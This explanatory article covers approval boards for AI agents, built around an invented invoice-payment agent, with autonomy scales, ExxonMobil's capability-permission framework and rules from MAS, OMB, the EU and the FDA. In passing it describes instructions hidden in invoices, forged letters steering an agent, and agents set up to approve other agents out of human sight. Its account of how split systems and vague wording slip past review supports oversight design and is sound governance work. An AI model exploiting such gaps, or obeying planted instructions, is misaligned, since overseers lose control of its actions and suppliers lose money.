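# Approval boards for AI agents: what they check, and how approval has worked in medicine, aviation and finance

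## What an approval board for AI agents decides

An AI agent, or agentic system, is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as sending email, changing records or paying money. An approval board is a body whose consent an organisation needs before it deploys such a system or gives it more autonomy. The applicant asks for that consent and submits a dossier of documents and test results. The board can refuse, or it can approve the system within operating limits, which set the tasks, sums, data, users and conditions the approval covers. Regulators have decided on new medicines and aircraft in much this way for decades. Boards for AI agents are far newer, and the schemes for them are mostly guidance and proposals.

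There is no agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and added case studies in May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework lists features that most agents share: they plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A language model does the planning, and tools connect it to databases, mail servers and payment systems. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, distinguishes agents from ordinary automation by whether one can define success without specifying every step. By this test, even a long script that copies invoice totals into a ledger in a fixed order is automation,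 while a system that has to work out for itself how to settle a disagreement with a supplier is an agent.

An agent's capability level (what it is technically able to do) is separate from its autonomy level (how much it may do at a given step without a person's involvement). According to the World Economic Forum, organisations can increasingly describe what an agent can do but often have no consistent way to decide what it is authorised to do. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for reaching deployment decisions, points out that the same language model can run a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot justify either deployment.

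### An agent for supplier invoices

One invented case will serve throughout. A company receives 10,000 invoices a month from its suppliers and wants an agent to handle them in five steps:

1. read the invoice;
2. match it to the order;
3. settle mismatches with the supplier by email;
4. change a supplier's bank details;
5. release the payment.

A step here is one action or decision for which the company can set autonomy separately, and these five differ a good deal. The agent will often catch a misread total when it compares the invoice with the order. An email to a supplier leaves the company and may concede a price. Bank details rarely change, but a fraudster would target this step because one convincing letter in a supplier's name can divert every later payment. Released money may be hard to get back. Volume also matters. At 21 working days a month, 10,000 invoices is about 476 a day,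 or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day.

### Four decisions that go by the name of approval

People use the word "approval" for at least four decisions about a system like this one. A company that mistakes one for another may run a risk that nobody has examined.

The firm that trained a language model tests it and decides whether to release it to the public or to some customers. Governments have begun to take part. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, the president told US agencies to design a voluntary framework for the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It is harder to establish how the arrangement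 works in practice, because the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, was calling it licensing in all but name. The framework concerns what a model could do in a cyberattack, so a company that uses an agent to pay invoices can learn almost nothing from the result about whether the agent will pay the right supplier.

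A regulator approves a product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most advanced AI, describes a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of safety experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration already work this way. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) stresses the combination of two powers, requiring the firm to run tests and using the test data to decide whether it may go on. Many rules restrict entry without requiring experiments, or require tests or disclosure without giving the regulator a veto. In drug approval the two powers support each other. The regulator can set detailed rules for trials because it needs the results for its decision.

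An organisation approves a particular agent for a particular workflow with particular permissions. In its playbook, the World Economic Forum calls the resulting document an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It records the agent's scope, its permitted and prohibited actions, the controls, the required evidence, the accountable owners and the review schedule. One agent technology may need several profiles, because a system that is harmless in one workflow can be dangerous in another. Before live operation, the owner of the deployment and the person accountable for its risk must both sign, with security or compliance staff where required. The playbook does not include a standing board; a board would bring the signatories together in one body that sees every application and can compare them. In the method Cuneo and colleagues describe, the decision either grants an operating envelope,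 meaning a defined set of permissions and limits, or withholds authorisation. Neither scheme has much of a track record. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and Cuneo and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested whether their method improves decisions.

Approving a single action while an agent runs is a separate decision from approving the agent's deployment. IMDA gives the examples of a person's consent before an agent deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount. By then, the organisation has already given the deployment what the guidance calls the "green light". Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional banking assistant. The client would approve every payment in the bank's own interface, and any later change to the payee or the amount would require a new approval. Even so, the bank at first authorises only engineering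 and evaluation, not deployment, because it has yet to build and test the controls that would hold the agent to what the client approved.

This section is mainly about how an organisation approves one use of an agent. It discusses model release and product approval where their record is instructive, and treats a person's approval of single actions as one of the limits a board can impose. Borrowing from product approval needs some care. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's regime rests on favourable conditions: the regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows most of what could go wrong, has methods for measuring it, and can make sure that testing takes place. They think frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, because it is hard to say what the regulated product is, the probability of some harms can't be estimated, and many parties share in building and using a system. A company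 deciding about its own invoice agent is better placed. It knows the applicant and can specify the version, tools and workflow. Most of the ways to mishandle an invoice were also well known before agents existed, but the weak point is the underlying model, which usually belongs to someone else.

### Why anyone checks beforehand

For a good deal of software, a company can sensibly skip approval, watch the results and pay for any damage. This works less well for agents, first because they can do harm that can't be undone. A clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry, but money sent to a fraudster's account may be gone before anybody looks, and a leaked customer file can't be made private again. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a legal study, cites the scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that regulation in advance can prevent harms that litigation would only compensate.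 Scherer also observes that AI may be hard to control once it is built, but that this doesn't make it harder to regulate beforehand.

The applicant also knows more than the people affected. The department that wants the invoice agent and the vendor that sells it know more about its weak points than the suppliers whose income depends on it. In the formal models that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, the firm likewise starts with better information about its product than the regulator has, but the regulator observes the experiments. Since the regulator probably sets a higher standard for going ahead than the firm would set for itself, the veto gives the firm a reason to run tests it would otherwise skip. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that a drug company cannot sell its drug if it fails to satisfy the regulator, whereas rich technology firms often budget for fines.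 Both arguments depend on refusals being upheld. If management routinely overturns an internal board's refusals, applicants have little reason to test more thoroughly, and suppliers are no better protected than before.

Speed is the consideration most specific to agents. The World Economic Forum warns that agents may act faster than review allows, that supervisors' attention fades, and that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, can make review a mere formality. IMDA says continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. In the invoice example, a clerk who approved every payment would have about a minute for each and no time for anything else. Monitoring after the event has a different weakness because it depends on somebody noticing the problem. Suppliers on thirty-day terms might not complain of missing money for a month, and by then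 the agent would have handled another 10,000 invoices.

Agents still need safeguards after approval. IMDA accepts that nobody can anticipate every risk and recommends gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. The World Economic Forum notes that a test environment cannot fully reproduce the complexity of live operation. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval coexists with liability and other rules in many fields, though with some friction. The case for checking first is strong for bank details and payments, where mistakes are costly and hard to reverse, and rather weak for reading invoices, where a clerk can easily correct them. A board would therefore waste most of its effort if it demanded the same proof for all five steps.

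### False approval and false refusal

A board can let through a system it should have stopped (a false approval) or stop or delay one it should have let through (a false refusal). If the board allows the invoice agent to change bank details unchecked, a thief may use a forged letter to redirect a supplier's money. If the board refuses the agent altogether, clerks keep doing the work for as long as the refusal lasts. If each invoice takes them six minutes, that is 1,000 hours a month. Clerks also make mistakes, and some fall for forged letters, so it is fairer to compare the agent with the clerks than with a perfect system.

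A board's mistaken approvals are easier to see than its mistaken refusals. A fraud has a date, a sum and a victim, but nobody files an incident report about the hours that a rejected agent might have saved. A board that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to become stricter than it should be. Managers with savings targets push the board to be more lenient, and it is hard to say in general which pressure is stronger.

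Recognising a false refusal requires knowing what standard the applicant failed to meet. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2026 about the American handling of new models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Anthropic's Claude Fable had come back with new guardrails after weeks offline, and OpenAI had delayed a rollout, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato is a critic of government vetting, but its objection applies equally to an internal board. Unless the board writes down what evidence would have been enough for approval, neither the applicant nor an auditor can tell whether a refusal was justified.

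Waiting does not solve the board's problem, because some residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards are in place, will always remain. But the board need not rule on the agent as a whole. It can let the invoice agent read and match invoices alone, require a person to confirm each change of bank details, and cap the payments the agent may release. Since changes of bank details are rare, confirming them takes little time and removes a large part of the danger. Permissions that look safe individually can still be dangerous together, so Cuneo and colleagues want the decision to cover the sequence of actions and the total exposure as well. With the invoice agent, for example, a thousand payments just under the cap can add up to a very large loss.

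### The procedure in order

An applicant proposes a deployment and describes the work. The applicant and the board then agree on an autonomy level for each step. The board states what evidence it requires, and people who do not gain from the approval check the dossier. The board then decides whether to approve the deployment, and attaches operating limits to any approval. Once the agent is running, its owner monitors it and brings material changes back to the board, which can narrow or withdraw the approval. An auditor periodically examines the board for false approvals and false refusals.

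## Who proposes a deployment and what the proposal must contain

The proposal for the invoice agent could come from the head of accounts payable, whose clerks do the work now, from the company's technical team, or from the vendor that sells the agent. Each knows something the others don't and gains something different from approval, so the choice of applicant affects what the board hears.

### Choosing the applicant

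The head of accounts payable knows which suppliers dispute every deduction and how often invoices arrive for cancelled orders, but probably doesn't know what the agent would do with an instruction hidden in an attachment. If the agent were approved, the department would have lower costs but would also have to deal with the agent's mistakes.

The technical team knows which systems the agent can reach, what the logs record and how to switch the agent off. But the team may have spent months on work that a refusal would waste, and if a supplier goes unpaid, another department handles the complaint. The vendor knows how its product has failed for other customers but has little reason to disclose this before a sale.

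The World Economic Forum divides the drafting between the agent's developers and the department that will use it. The developers document the agent's declared skills, known limitations, data sources, tools and safety assumptions. The department defines the agent's role, its authority and the events that need a check. Cuneo and colleagues suggest that the owner of the use case and a technical architect lead the assessment together, with help from operations, security, privacy and compliance staff.

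Several people can draft a proposal that has a single applicant. In the invoice case, the head of accounts payable should apply, because nobody else in the group is responsible for paying suppliers the right amount. This manager might sign technical statements without understanding them, so it helps if the technical team and the vendor sign their own parts and the board can question them directly.

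One named person should own the outcome. The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to taking on an employee, but notes that an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect, so people have to supply what it lacks. If five managers each owned one step of the invoice process and the agent paid a fraudster, all five could have a good excuse: the letter looked genuine, the record was up to date, and the payment went to the account on file. A single owner would have no such excuse, provided they had the power to stop the agent. Without that power, they would be blamed for a payment they couldn't prevent.

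The deployment owner should not also be the person who accepts the risk on the company's behalf. In the World Economic Forum's playbook, the risk owner signs alongside the deployment owner and must also approve any later expansion of authority.

The applicant also carries the burden of proof, because it benefits from approval and has the information or can demand it from the vendor as a condition of purchase. If the board had to prove that an agent was dangerous, the applicant would have an incentive to test and disclose little. Cuneo and colleagues build this burden into AI-GRACE by rating every safeguard the deployment needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A payment lock that nobody has tested with this agent counts as not yet demonstrated, and the applicant has to show that it works. They add that owning a testing tool doesn't show that the agent passed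 any tests.

A heavy burden of proof will lead boards to reject some sound proposals, especially from small teams that can't afford much testing. The usual remedy is to ask for less proof where less can go wrong, which requires a reliable way to sort proposals by potential harm.

### The contents of the dossier

The table shows what a dossier for the invoice agent might contain. The items draw on records that the World Economic Forum and Cuneo et al. recommend, but the entries are invented.

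| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut clerks' time from six minutes an invoice to two, with no more wrong payments than clerks make now |
| Map of the process | The five steps, who hands over to whom, and the exceptions, such as part deliveries |
| Tools and permissions | Read access to invoices and orders; one mail account; write access to supplier records; access to the payment system up to a cap |
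| Data | Prices, bank details and contact names; what the agent stores between invoices; which outside firms receive any of it |
| People affected | Suppliers, their staff, and the company's own clerks |
| Possible failures | A forged letter, a payment sent twice, a price conceded by email, instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Fallback | Who stops the agent, and who handles the next day's invoices |
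| Autonomy requested | For each step, whether the agent prepares the action, acts after a person consents, or acts alone |

A statement of purpose is useful only if the applicant could fail to meet its definition of success. In their fictional banking example, Cuneo and colleagues count a request to explain and pay an electricity bill as complete when the client has a correct explanation and the payment the client approved has gone through. Pending payments, unresolved conversations and repeat calls to correct errors do not count. Cuneo and colleagues also require the applicant to name a credible alternative to the agent, such as conventional automation or a service run by people. An ordinary script may read invoices in a standard format well enough, in which case there is no reason to take on the risks of an agent.

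The applicant should also list what the agent will not do. The fictional bank excludes credit scoring, decisions on product eligibility and investment trading. The company might exclude adding new suppliers and paying in advance. Listing exclusions makes it much easier to notice later if the agent's job has grown.

Listing possible failures separately can make a serious danger look like several moderate ones. For example, a forged letter could lead to changed bank details, then a payment to a thief, then an unpaid supplier who stops delivering. If the security, finance and purchasing teams each record only their own part, nobody may rate the whole sequence as severe. Cuneo and colleagues therefore treat such a chain as one scenario, with one decision owner and an estimate of its likelihood and consequences under stated assumptions.

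Applicants are likely to neglect the fallback because it costs money. Processing 476 invoices a day by hand, at six minutes each, takes almost 48 hours of work, or six full-time clerks. If the company has moved those six people to other jobs, it can no longer carry out a plan to "revert to manual processing". The dossier should name the people who would do the work and say how long the company could operate without the agent.

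To document the autonomy a proposal requests, the World Economic Forum recommends a register of consequential events, meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security or similar effect. The register should record why each event matters, whether it can be reversed, what check it requires, who approves it and where doubtful cases go. By default, the agent gets only the permissions its job needs. An applicant who wants the agent to change bank details on its own would therefore have to justify that request separately, and could not rely on the agent's good results in reading invoices.

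The same dossier would be excessive for a tool that sorts one clerk's inbox. The World Economic Forum lets organisations match the amount of detail to the risk. Cuneo and colleagues say the required information can be kept in records the organisation already has.

### Technical support, permission and acceptance of risk

A complete proposal can still mislead a board if everyone treats good test results as permission to deploy. Cuneo and colleagues separate three conditions for deployment: evidence that the technology supports the proposed use; permission under law, contract and the organisation's own policy; and an accountable person's decision to accept the residual risk. They stress that none of these establishes the others.

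Suppose tests show that the agent detects forged letters better than the clerks do. The company's contract with a supplier may still require a named employee to confirm any change of bank details by telephone, in which case the company has technical evidence for the deployment but not permission. Or the tests may look good and the contracts may allow the deployment, but the finance director may be unwilling to answer for the frauds that will still get through. Then no accountable person has accepted the risk, and more testing will help only if it changes the director's mind.

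To establish whether a deployment is permitted, Cuneo and colleagues have applicants keep a register that separates laws and regulations from contracts, professional duties, internal policies and strategic commitments. A company can change its own policies and may be able to renegotiate a contract, but it can't waive the law, and its revenue or cost targets don't override legal duties. If an applicant lists all of these as "compliance", the board can't tell which obstacles the company can remove.

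Good components do not guarantee technical support. The fictional bank already has adequate identity checks and payment services, but their connection to the new assistant counts as not yet demonstrated. Even after the board approves a design, the applicant must show before deployment that the finished system matches the design.

This separation is probably the most useful part of AI-GRACE for a board, because it shows whether engineers, lawyers or management must act after a refusal. It can't correct a bad judgement within any of the three areas. Cuneo and colleagues concede that incomplete evidence or missed risks can leave a deployment exposed even after the assessment is complete.

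### Sorting proposals by risk

If the full board examined every proposal, trivial ones would delay serious ones, and staff would learn to avoid asking for approval. Some agents will appear without a proposal, since employees can now build them with simple tools. The World Economic Forum accepts that some of these can stay local. An agent should enter formal review once it interacts with enterprise systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions.

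At the invoice company, a clerk's private tool that summarises invoices already open on the screen would need no application if the company has cleared the underlying software for such data. An agent that reads invoices and proposes matches could get a light review, in which one person from outside the department checks a short form. Proposals to let an agent send emails that can commit the company, change bank details or make payments would go to the full board.

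An agent's access to tools is a good first guide to its risk, but Cuneo and colleagues point out that recommendations can have serious effects even when the agent executes nothing. If an agent labelled some suppliers "suspicious" and clerks then held back payment, a small supplier could run out of cash.

Working across organisations also raises the risk. The World Economic Forum distinguishes deployments within one organisation, across several organisations on a shared platform, and across platforms with no central authority. The invoice agent may start in the first kind of deployment and move into another without anyone deciding that it should. If a supplier starts using its own agent to answer the invoice agent's emails, two systems with different limits on their authority will be negotiating prices, and it may be unclear which of their promises are binding.

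The applicant should not make the final decision on the level of review, because a lower level saves it weeks of work. Instead, the applicant could answer a page of factual questions (can the agent send messages outside the company, can it move money, can a person undo what it does?), and someone who works for the board could choose the level. That choice must stay provisional until the applicant has specified the agent's tools, memory and controls, which the World Economic Forum puts before the final risk classification. Occasional checks on proposals that received no review would show whether the questions are working.

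### Split systems and vague descriptions

Any threshold gives applicants a reason to stay below it. Suppose the full board examines only agents that can release more than €10,000 a day. A department could propose four agents, each serving a different group of suppliers and limited to €9,000 a day. Together they could release €36,000 a day without any of the proposals reaching the full board.

Dividing a system by task is harder to notice. One team may propose an agent that updates supplier records but makes no payments, while another proposes an agent that pays only the account on file. Each description is accurate, and each agent looks fairly safe. When both run, however, a forged letter can lead the first agent to change a supplier's bank details and the second to pay the new account, without any person seeing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies often buy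 and build software in pieces.

The World Economic Forum recommends that organisations authorise collaborating agents as one system, including their shared tools and how they coordinate. It also proposes that an agent receiving a request from another agent may do only what both have permission to do. An agent without payment rights therefore couldn't get a payment made by sending a request to the payment agent. This rule would not stop the forged letter, because the records agent is allowed to change the record and the payment agent is allowed to pay the account on file, and neither needs to call the other. Reviewing the two agents separately would miss this danger even if each had the right permissions.

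Agents can also interfere with each other without any fraud. Cuneo and colleagues mention the risk that a bank client's investment agent uses up cash reserved for a bill the client has approved. Agents that run on the same model share its flaws, so one successful trick may work on all of them at once.

A board could assess agents together when one can write something that another relies on for an action that is costly or hard to undo, or when several draw on the same money. By this test, the board should assess the records agent and the payment agent together but can leave out a tool that books meeting rooms. If boards combined all agents that share anything, a large company might end up with a single enormous application.

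An applicant can also avoid scrutiny with vague wording. "Supports communication with suppliers" could mean drafting polite reminders or accepting a higher price. In the World Economic Forum's profile, the authority section is complete only when it marks permissions as permitted, conditional or prohibited and lists a check and an approver for every consequential event. A board can go further and prohibit any action the dossier does not list, so that vague wording leaves the applicant with fewer permissions.

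### What regulators require

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk that include several of these practices. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). They cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems will take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle and on staff and technical capability will follow on 7 October 2028.

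Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains that under MAS's draft of November 2025, institutions would identify their uses of AI, list them in an inventory and assess how much each one matters. The assessment covers impact (what happens to the firm, its customers and others if the system fails), complexity, and reliance, including the system's autonomy and how closely people oversee it. Where AI was not an integrated part of a business process, basic policies would be enough. The final guidelines keep this general approach. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists identifying and assessing AI risks, and taking measures in proportion to risk, among the key expectations.

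An inventory makes it harder to split a system unnoticed, because a reviewer can see the records agent and the payment agent on the same list. The rating protects less if the institution assesses each entry separately. Under the final guidelines, institutions are also accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

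MAS has not created a licence for each agent. Hogan Lovells described the draft as non-binding but expected MAS to look at AI governance in its inspections. Before the final text appeared, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had not committed to making a separate framework mandatory. That framework covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, so the most relevant details are undecided.

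In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, set binding rules for the agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions that reflect the expected use and complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review within the agency and an acceptance of the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

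An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports waivers to OMB and publishes a summary. Written reasons are a safeguard because an outsider can compare them across agencies. But the same officer is responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, and so has some interest in granting waivers.

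Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it or sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment before placing it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation and declares that the system conforms, without needing an outside body to agree. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

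A provider can itself conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document that conclusion. The provider therefore writes the description that determines how much scrutiny its product gets, and it has an interest in keeping that description modest.

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Classification depends on the intended purpose, and Cuneo and colleagues note that even a banking assistant is not automatically high-risk. Paying a company's suppliers is not a listed use, so the invoice agent could probably start work in the EU without a conformity assessment. Any demand for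 a dossier would then have to come from the company itself.

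## Setting the autonomy level for each step

Any single autonomy level for the whole invoice process would be wrong for most of the work, though choosing one could save the company time. If a clerk had to approve every action because changing bank details is dangerous, that would include the reading of all 10,000 invoices. Letting the agent act alone because reading is harmless would also let it redirect a supplier's money in response to a forged letter.

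A single accuracy figure has a similar fault. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated. The chance that an invoice passes through all five steps without an error is then 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or about 95.1%, so about 490 of 10,000 invoices would contain at least one error. This calculation shows why the accuracy of one step should not be quoted as the accuracy of the process, but it is a poor guide to harm. Most invoices match their orders and involve no change of bank details, so they go through only three of the steps. If all 10,000 did, about 297 would contain an error, and the matching step would expose some of those. A board that knew only the total also could not tell whether the errors were misread dates or payments to thieves.

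The autonomy levels of neighbouring steps depend on each other. A wrong account number causes no loss until a payment goes out. The board can therefore put a check when the number changes, before the first payment to the new account, or both.

### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale of autonomy. At the first level, the person does the whole job. Over the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At the fifth level, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at the sixth, it informs the person of its choice and acts unless the person stops it in time. Above that, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

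The difference between the fifth and sixth levels matters a good deal for payments, though many companies would call both "human oversight". If the clerk who watches the invoice agent goes home ill, an agent at the fifth level waits for consent, and some suppliers get their money late. An agent at the sixth level needs only the absence of a veto, so it sends every payment, including the wrong ones.

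Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the part the user plays. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers can make separately from capability. To illustrate this, they keep the model, the tools and the user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States the same at every level.

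At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and the user comments on it and can pause it, but may be unable to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver, who is involved only when the consequences are high. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can do little more than shut the agent down in an emergency.

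The "user" on this scale can be another AI agent. A company could therefore run the invoice agent at level 4 with a second agent as its approver, and no person would see the payments. A board that uses the scale should state in writing that the approver must be a person.

IMDA adapts these roles into four degrees of human involvement: the person approves every action, works alongside the agent, approves only critical steps, or observes. In IMDA's examples, an agent working alongside a person asks before significant steps, such as making a payment. At the next level, it asks only before critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. For the invoice company, this small difference in wording amounts to about 300 hours of work a month.

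Autonomy is also distinct from what an agent can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can do very little. Another agent may have many tools but ask the user at every turn. The board can therefore reduce a danger by requiring consent before an action or by removing the tool that makes it possible. Removing the tool is safer where the job allows it, because the protection doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. If the invoice agent has no write access to supplier records, a forged letter cannot make it change one.

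### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

A scale of user roles names the possible levels of autonomy but gives a board no method for choosing between them. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Separating Capability from Permission* and offer a procedure developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. The company had run an AI review process for two years, with risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard of projects. The paper reports that this process worked well for older systems but didn't define an agent or include a way to assign autonomy.

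They use two scales of five levels, A1 to A5 for allowed autonomy and C1 to C5 for capability.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for one limited task | Gives a result when called, such as recognising a pattern |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry out every action | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
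| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent acts over several steps under supervision | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define |
| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but do not approve individual actions | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes decisions within them | Runs whole operations, monitors them and adapts |

Reviewers begin with capability, which sets a ceiling, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they consider a lower level, down to A1. In the rare case where even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system before the company can deploy it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to end up between A1 and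 A3. As a general rule, they say, an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for.

The ceiling looks too strict for simple tools. A program that only recognises text on invoices would rank as C1, and could run only when a person called it. But an accounts department could safely leave it running all night, because it can only produce text for someone to use in the morning. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may deserve greater freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. The ceiling makes more sense as a warning against giving an agent open-ended work that it can't do.

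#### The data-repair system

The live sensor data from ExxonMobil's drilling operations sometimes has gaps. An agentic system finds them, reads job logs to work out the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. A supervising agent divides the work among specialised agents. Each specialised agent ranks only as C3, but together they can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4.

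The company allows it autonomy level A3. A badly chosen repair job can corrupt data that other systems rely on, waste computing power, or lower data quality without anyone noticing. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The reviewers did not go down to A2, where people would carry out every repair, because staff can check the repaired data against an independent record, each agent reasons over only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. The system also passes the user's identity through to each tool, limits how often the agents can repeat a loop, and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

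Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A repair that subtly lowers data quality can in principle be reversed, but other systems may use the bad data for weeks before anyone looks. The independent record is therefore probably the more important of the two reasons for A3, because the supervisor can use it to discover the mistake.

#### The engineering adviser

The other system helps engineers at oil and gas wells, who have about 20,000 field reports a year to review. It searches databases and operating procedures, interprets drawings, follows sensor readings and calculates equipment sizes. Each question goes to one specialist agent along an established route, so the reviewers rated the system C3. The company allows it only A2, so it can recommend an equipment size, but an engineer decides and people do the work.

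The reasons are the reverse of those for data repair. There is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against, and a correct reading often depends on an engineer's experience. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well, and an error could also endanger people. Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch.

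It is less clear how often the reviewer will catch bad advice. If nobody can verify the output independently, the engineer will struggle to verify it too. Twenty thousand reports a year is about 80 per working day, and the engineers use the system because they can't easily read them all. The company limits the danger with fixed checks, including checks against the laws of physics, and keeps the system away from physical equipment. But A2 protects the wells only as far as the engineers can tell good advice from bad, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their scale that advice can degrade people's decisions.

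Both cases are ExxonMobil's account of its own choices, without error rates, and Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of the framework to future work, so the cases don't show that the chosen levels were right. They do show how the company chose supervised action in one case and advice in the other by considering whether people can check the output and whether they can undo the action. The invoice agent's steps divide in much the same way. A clerk can correct a misread total by comparing it with the invoice, but has to contact the supplier to check a letter announcing a new bank account.

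A3 also covers arrangements that a board should distinguish. An agent at this level may need a person's approval for an action, or may act without approval if the action is reversible or some other safeguard limits the damage. Sheridan and Verplank would have put these at different levels. If a board writes only "A3" beside a payment step, the technical team could reasonably build either a button to approve the payment or a button to undo it, so the board should specify the safeguard as well as the level.

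### The FDA's two-axis grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with a grid for judging their risk. One axis measures what the software does, from giving non-directive output, to directing an action, to acting under a health professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, a risk-management standard that also considers both the probability and severity of harm. More autonomy means less oversight, so an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm.

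Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates the activity axis by contrasting a score for the risk of future heart trouble, which is non-directive, with telling a patient to seek emergency care, which directs an action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples with different consequences. Advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

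The insulin example shows that an agent can be unsafe even if it only advises, though people often assume otherwise. An instruction is just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. In the invoice company, suppose the agent may not change bank details but labels each supplier's letter "genuine" or "suspicious", and a clerk makes the changes. The clerk formally decides, but if the clerk always follows the label, the agent is directing payments to new accounts, and a wrong label loses as much money as a wrong change.

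The grid has no regulatory force. The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is for discussion, is neither draft nor final guidance, and doesn't set expectations for the evidence in future applications. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Formal policy may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For AI devices more broadly, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

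Covington points out that the agency's paper also doesn't specify how much scrutiny to expect in each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes for medical devices. A developer can work out that an insulin adviser is riskier than a skin-cream adviser, but not what they must prove about either one, which is what an applicant would most want to know.

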